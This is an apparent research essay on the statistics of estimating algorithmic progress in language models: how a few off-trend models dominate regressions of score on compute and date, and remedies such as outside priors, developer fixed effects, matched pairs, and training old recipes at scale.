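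The revised version of the study extrapolates this to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, a better balance of size and data gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, these totals imply doubling times of about 11 months at the larger scale and 31 months at the smaller one.

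The extrapolated total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction puts it anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The small-scale result doesn't depend on the extrapolation and is the stronger evidence that progress at that scale was slow.

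Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5 times. It compares this with a gain of 10 to 50 times, taken from the literature, for the transformer at large scale.

### Small recent and large early models measure different things

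If gains grow with scale, the two kinds of off-trend model provide evidence about different quantities. Comparing a small recent model with an older one of the same size measures progress at small scale, while comparing a large early model with a later one of the same size measures it at large scale.

To illustrate this, suppose that the scores of the eight invented models follow

score = log-compute + 0.2 · log-compute · year

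Each year of progress now adds 0.2 points per unit of log-compute. Model B has a log-compute of 2, so it scores 0.4 points above the on-trend model with the same compute for each year between their release dates. Model A has a log-compute of 3, so it scores 0.6 points below its on-trend counterpart for each year between theirs. With the methods of year 0, a tenfold increase in compute adds one point, so these gaps correspond to doubling times of 9 months at B's scale and 6 months at A's. The straight-line regression gives the following results.

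| Models in the fit | b | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.50 | 1.50 | 10.8 months |
| Without A | 0.22 | 1.78 | 29 months |
| Without B | 0.78 | 1.22 | 5.7 months |

Removing one model changes the doubling time by a factor of two or more, even though every score is exactly right. Removing A or B makes the estimate depend on progress at the other model's scale, which changes what the fit measures. The refits exaggerate the difference between the two scales because extra compute improves scores more with newer methods, and a single k can't represent that.

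The perplexity study has few large early models, so scale dependence by itself would tend to make its estimated rate of progress slower than the rate at the frontier, as in the row without A. This makes it harder to attribute the study's fast rate to scale dependence alone.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* nevertheless calls the 8-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. In its example, everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold during that scaling, a comparison with LSTMs would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, even though nobody had invented anything since 2018.

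The essay uses nanochat, a small recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, as a check on its view. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay splits this 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. The last two multiply to 40, which over seven years is a doubling time of about 16 months. This is slower progress than the perplexity study's estimate, as we would expect at small scale, but the breakdown is a guess.

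The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each uses more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

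Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. Davidson argues that the distortion is small if a company compares each new model with its own methods from a year earlier. In a made-up example, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. To hold compute fixed, the company would instead train a model using its 2026 methods and the 10²⁵ FLOP it used for its 2025 model. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, a gain of 2.5 times.

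The two answers are close because compute only tripled between the models. In a cross-model fit over a decade, compute grows by about seven orders of magnitude, so Davidson's reassurance doesn't apply.

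## Making the estimate depend on more than a few models

An estimate can depend on a few models even if all of them belong in the fit. To reduce that dependence, a researcher needs information about the compute coefficient, k, or the date coefficient, b, from another source. Each such source adds an assumption.

### Taking k from outside the fit

Off-trend models matter so much because the same data are used to estimate both k and b. A researcher who already knows k can subtract k · log10(compute) from every score and regress the remainder on release date. Every early or late model then helps determine b, even if it is exactly on the trend.

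The outside value of k can come from scaling experiments, which train one recipe at several sizes, or from model families such as LLaMA. If the value is uncertain, the researcher can use it as a prior, which works like adding a row to the data. Suppose the prior for k is centred on k₀ with standard deviation τ, and the scores have scatter s. The added row then has a log-compute of s/τ, a score of k₀ · s/τ, and zeros for the date and the constant.

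The table applies this to the eight invented models, with a scatter of 0.3 and a true doubling time of 7.2 months. In Case 1, B scores 0.5 points too high. In Case 2, B still scores 0.5 points too high, and A scores 0.5 points too low.

| Treatment of k | Share of information on b/k from A and B | Doubling time, Case 1 | Doubling time, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the eight models | 97% | 5.7 months | 4.5 months |
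| Prior of 1 ± 0.1 | 71% | 6.1 months | 5.2 months |
| Fixed at 1 | 42% | 6.7 months | 6.2 months |

Fixing k also reveals the masking in Case 2. The joint regression fits all eight scores perfectly, but with k fixed at 1, A and B lie 0.29 points from the line, on opposite sides.

The new assumption is that the outside k is right for these models. Let g and f be the slopes of straight lines fitted to score and log-compute against release date, using all the models. Then b = g − k · f, and so

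b/k = g/k − f

Across the eight models, with correct scores, scores rise by 1 point a year (g) and log-compute rises by 0.5 (f). Without A and B, which flatten both lines, the rises would be 1.5 and 1. A k that is 20% too low gives a gain of 5.6 times a year instead of 3.2, and one that is 20% too high gives 2.2. Estimates of k from real models differ by more than 20%. The transformer exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 from another study with the same tokenizer, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. If the true k in the example were 1 and a researcher used a value too high by the ratio of 0.154 to 0.093, the estimated gain would drop from 3.2 to 1.3 times a year.

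### Constants for periods and developers

A different approach is to keep k in the regression but compare only similar models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The score is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for guessing. The regression predicts this score from log-compute and fixed effects, which are separate constants for each of three periods and for each developer or group of developers.

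Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. With compute and the developer constant held fixed, the log-odds are 0.69 higher for a model from the last period than for one from the first. The efficiency gain between the two periods is therefore a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. Their midpoints are about 19 months apart, which gives a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the total gain is a factor of 11.

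The design has an important advantage over the older datasets because many models are far from the compute trend, so no single one is likely to dominate the estimate. At 4.1 times a year, compute would grow about 34-fold in two and a half years, but the model at the 95th percentile of this dataset used 1,321 times as much compute as the one at the 5th.

The number of independent comparisons is much smaller than 809, though. Only ten developers, with 122 models in total, have their own constants. For these models, the period effects come from comparing a developer's later models with its earlier ones. The other 687 models share three constants, for small, medium and large developers, so one company's 2024 model is compared with another company's 2023 model. The paper also traces 770 models on its main leaderboard to 211 base models. A new fine-tuned version of an old base model gets a new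 date but keeps roughly the old compute figure. Its higher score may reflect better fine-tuning, but it is little evidence of how much compute it takes to train a model from scratch.

The result also changes a lot between samples. The paper states the first gain in the table, and the others follow from its coefficients.

| Sample | Models | k | Gain from first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
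| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Their models with less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| Their models with more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

The 2.2-fold gain is the closest to a comparison within developers, but it is imprecise: its period effect is 0.31 with a standard error of 0.23, which is compatible with both no progress and a gain of about 7-fold. The 51-fold gain is so large in large part because its k is low. With the k of 0.89 from all 122 models, the same period effect would imply an 8-fold gain. Splitting the sample by compute leaves less variation for estimating k, and many of the largest models have only rough compute estimates.

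In the full sample, the whole gain appears between the first and middle periods. Progress may have paused after that, but the mix of developers and fine-tuned models could also have changed.

Fixed effects assume that a developer's advantage stays constant. If Alibaba improved faster than everyone else, for example, one constant for its Qwen models couldn't represent that. Period constants also treat all models released in the same nine to twelve months as simultaneous. If later models in a period have both more compute and better methods, the estimate of k includes some of the progress from those methods. The paper's estimate of k rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and 0.80 in the next two, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

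Restricting the data to one developer removes differences between developers but can make collinearity worse. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The scores are unusually comparable, but losses and dates alone can't show how much of the sevenfold acceleration came from extra compute rather than better methods.

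### Matched pairs

Two models with similar scores and very different training compute can give a rate of algorithmic progress without a regression. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including a 10% allowance for later training stages. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher in its reasoning mode.

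Compute therefore fell by a factor of 11 while performance rose. At that pace, efficiency would improve at least 46-fold in a year, doubling every 2.2 months or faster. Comparing the two models doesn't require an estimate of k, because correcting for the newer model's higher score could only make progress look faster. The comparison also holds the developer constant and shows that a gain this large is possible in under eight months.

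This comparison doesn't show that such gains are typical. The person who made it chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency, and another pair could give a very different rate. The short interval of 7.5 months also magnifies errors. If one compute figure is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly gain changes by a factor of 2^(12/7.5), or about 3, so the estimated 46-fold yearly gain could instead be 15-fold or 140-fold. The same error would change the yearly gain from comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 by only about 14%, because that comparison spans five years. However, it requires a value of k.

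A pair of models also can't separate the effects of the changes between them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, reasons before answering, and learned partly from larger Qwen3 models whose compute isn't in its total. Reasoning made it write about 60 million tokens on the Intelligence Index tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. But because it is so much smaller, it used only about a third as much compute to write its tokens as the older model did. So extra compute at use time doesn't explain this result, but the larger Qwen3 models' training compute might explain part of it.

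A fairer approach is to choose pairs of models by a rule set in advance, such as comparing every developer's consecutive releases, and report the results for all the pairs. This amounts to a regression on changes within developers, and the spread of the results shows how unusual any one pair is.

### Training the missing models

The most direct remedy is to train the kinds of models missing from the historical data, using old recipes with a lot of compute and new recipes with little. The regression then uses the date of each model's recipe, not the date of its training run.

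The partial-leverage formula shows how much one run can add. The information on b is proportional to Σe², the sum of squared date residuals. Adding a model raises this sum by

d² / (1 + h₀)

where d is the number of years between the new model's date and the date that the existing regression predicts from its compute. The term h₀ is 1/n plus the model's squared distance from mean log-compute, divided by the sum of those squared distances for the existing models. An on-trend model has a d close to zero and adds almost nothing.

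Suppose a researcher takes the year-0 recipe from the eight-model example and trains it with a log-compute of 5, the same as the largest on-trend model. The regression predicts a date of 4.58 for that much compute, so d is 0 − 4.58 = −4.58. With h₀ = 0.47, the run adds d²/(1 + h₀) = 21.0/1.47, or 14.3.

| Models in the fit | Σe² | Standard error of b, relative to the original | Combined share of A and B |
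|---|---|---|---|
| Original eight | 17.5 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Plus 54 on-trend models | 17.9 | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Plus the old recipe at large scale | 31.8 | 0.74 | 47% |
| Plus the newest recipe at small scale as well | 42.3 | 0.64 | 31% |

A single well-placed run would raise the sum more than any number of on-trend models, which could not bring it above 18. Adding both runs, with correct scores, would change the estimated doubling time in Case 2 from 4.5 months to 6.3. This assumes that the new scores are as noisy as the old ones and measure the same thing.

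Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, describe an experiment of this kind. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two, with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since they chose the compute, it didn't rise with the date of the recipe. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

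At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. When the two were measured together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year (one-standard-deviation interval 1.49 to 1.65), doubling about every 18 months. This compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, a third of the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate gains. Patel and Han describe the gains from data and models as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores, but the gains clearly overlap when measured in compute.

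The results of experiments like this depend on the researchers' choices instead of on a few published models. A different recipe or dataset for 2019 or 2025 would change the result. For instance, the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, code and legal opinions that help little on these tests. All the models also shared one tokenizer, so the study leaves out any progress in tokenization.

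A harder problem is that old recipes may not work at large scale. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile even in small runs. They suggest that the main value of newer model designs was to make large amounts of compute usable. If researchers stabilise an old recipe with modern techniques, they are no longer testing that recipe, but if they let it fail, the measured gain from newer recipes could be almost unlimited. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which repairs to allow and give every recipe the same tuning budget.

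Because the effects of algorithmic changes depend on scale, small runs can show only so much about the frontier, and Epoch AI's 2026 survey suggests experiments at larger scales. These need not be expensive. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 7,000 hours to perform 10²² FLOP, a thousand times the largest budget in Patel and Han's study. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14,000, although tuning would multiply that cost and old designs may run inefficiently on modern chips.

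If experiments are impossible, Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes how much compute a developer uses without affecting the quality of its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, though a developer that is short of chips may work harder on efficiency, which would affect its methods too.

### Why robust regression helps little

The usual kind of robust regression can fail to limit the influence of high-leverage models. It limits the effect of bad data points by fitting the data, reducing the weight of points with large residuals and repeating. But high-leverage models pull the fit towards themselves, so their residuals are small and their weight may not be reduced.

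In Case 1, B's wrong score and A's correct one both have residuals of 0.19, while the six on-trend models have residuals of −0.06. A robust fit that starts from least squares therefore reduces the weights of A and B equally. Because the estimate is a compromise between A and B, this doesn't change b or k, and the doubling time stays at 5.7 months.

Minimising absolute instead of squared residuals doesn't solve the problem either. In Case 1, every doubling time from 4.5 to 7.2 months gives the same total absolute residual, and the software will return one of them, possibly without warning that the others fit equally well. Some methods reduce the weight of high-leverage points whatever their residuals, but this throws away the information that separates the effect of date from that of compute.

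Robust regression works better when the data include several off-trend models, because an error in one of them then produces a large residual. With the two experimental runs added, B's residual in Case 1 rises to 0.37, more than twice as large as any other. A robust fit would then correctly reduce B's weight and leave the others mostly unchanged.

### What to report

Readers can judge how much a fit depends on a few models if the researcher reports the following results, shown here for Case 1.

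| Result | Case 1 |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain with all models | 4.3× |
| Models by name, ranked by partial leverage for b | A 48.6%, B 48.6%, all others 1.0% or less |
| Range with one model removed | 3.2× (without B) to 6.3× (without A) |
| Range with one family removed | The same if A and B have different developers; no estimate if they share one |
| Smallest set whose removal halves or doubles the rate | A and B, which leaves the rate undetermined |
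| Exclusions, with reasons | B, if its developer confirms that it tuned the model to the benchmark |
| Results with and without each exclusion | 4.3× with B, 3.2× without |

Halving or doubling the rate should mean halving or doubling b/k, because b/k determines the doubling time. Halving b/k reduces a gain of 10 times a year to 3.2 times, not 5.

The range of estimates from removing one model family at a time can be more informative than a confidence interval. In the capability-index study, that range was roughly 4 to 10 times a year. Researchers should also publish their data and code, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does, so that others can calculate the ranking or test different exclusions.

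### From a range to a forecast

A forecast should use the whole range, because yearly gains compound. If training compute stays fixed for two years, a gain of 3 times a year multiplies effective compute by 9, and a gain of 10 times a year multiplies it by 100. Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives multipliers from 4 to 2,500.

Forecasts of scores differ much less. In the first example, on-trend scores rose by 1.1 points each year while compute grew fourfold each year, so 0.6k + b had to equal 1.1. A faster rate of progress therefore comes with a smaller k, so each factor of ten in effective compute adds fewer points.

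| | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1.02 | 0.69 |
| Growth in effective compute over two years, fixed compute | 9× | 100× |
| Rise in score over two years, fixed compute | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Rise in score over two years, compute growing fourfold a year | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

If compute keeps growing as before, the two rates predict the same scores. Their predictions differ only when compute growth changes, which is when forecasters most need to know the rate.

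Even then, the calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its old pace after compute stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. If they are right, efficiency would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing, and both the 9 and the 100 would be too high.
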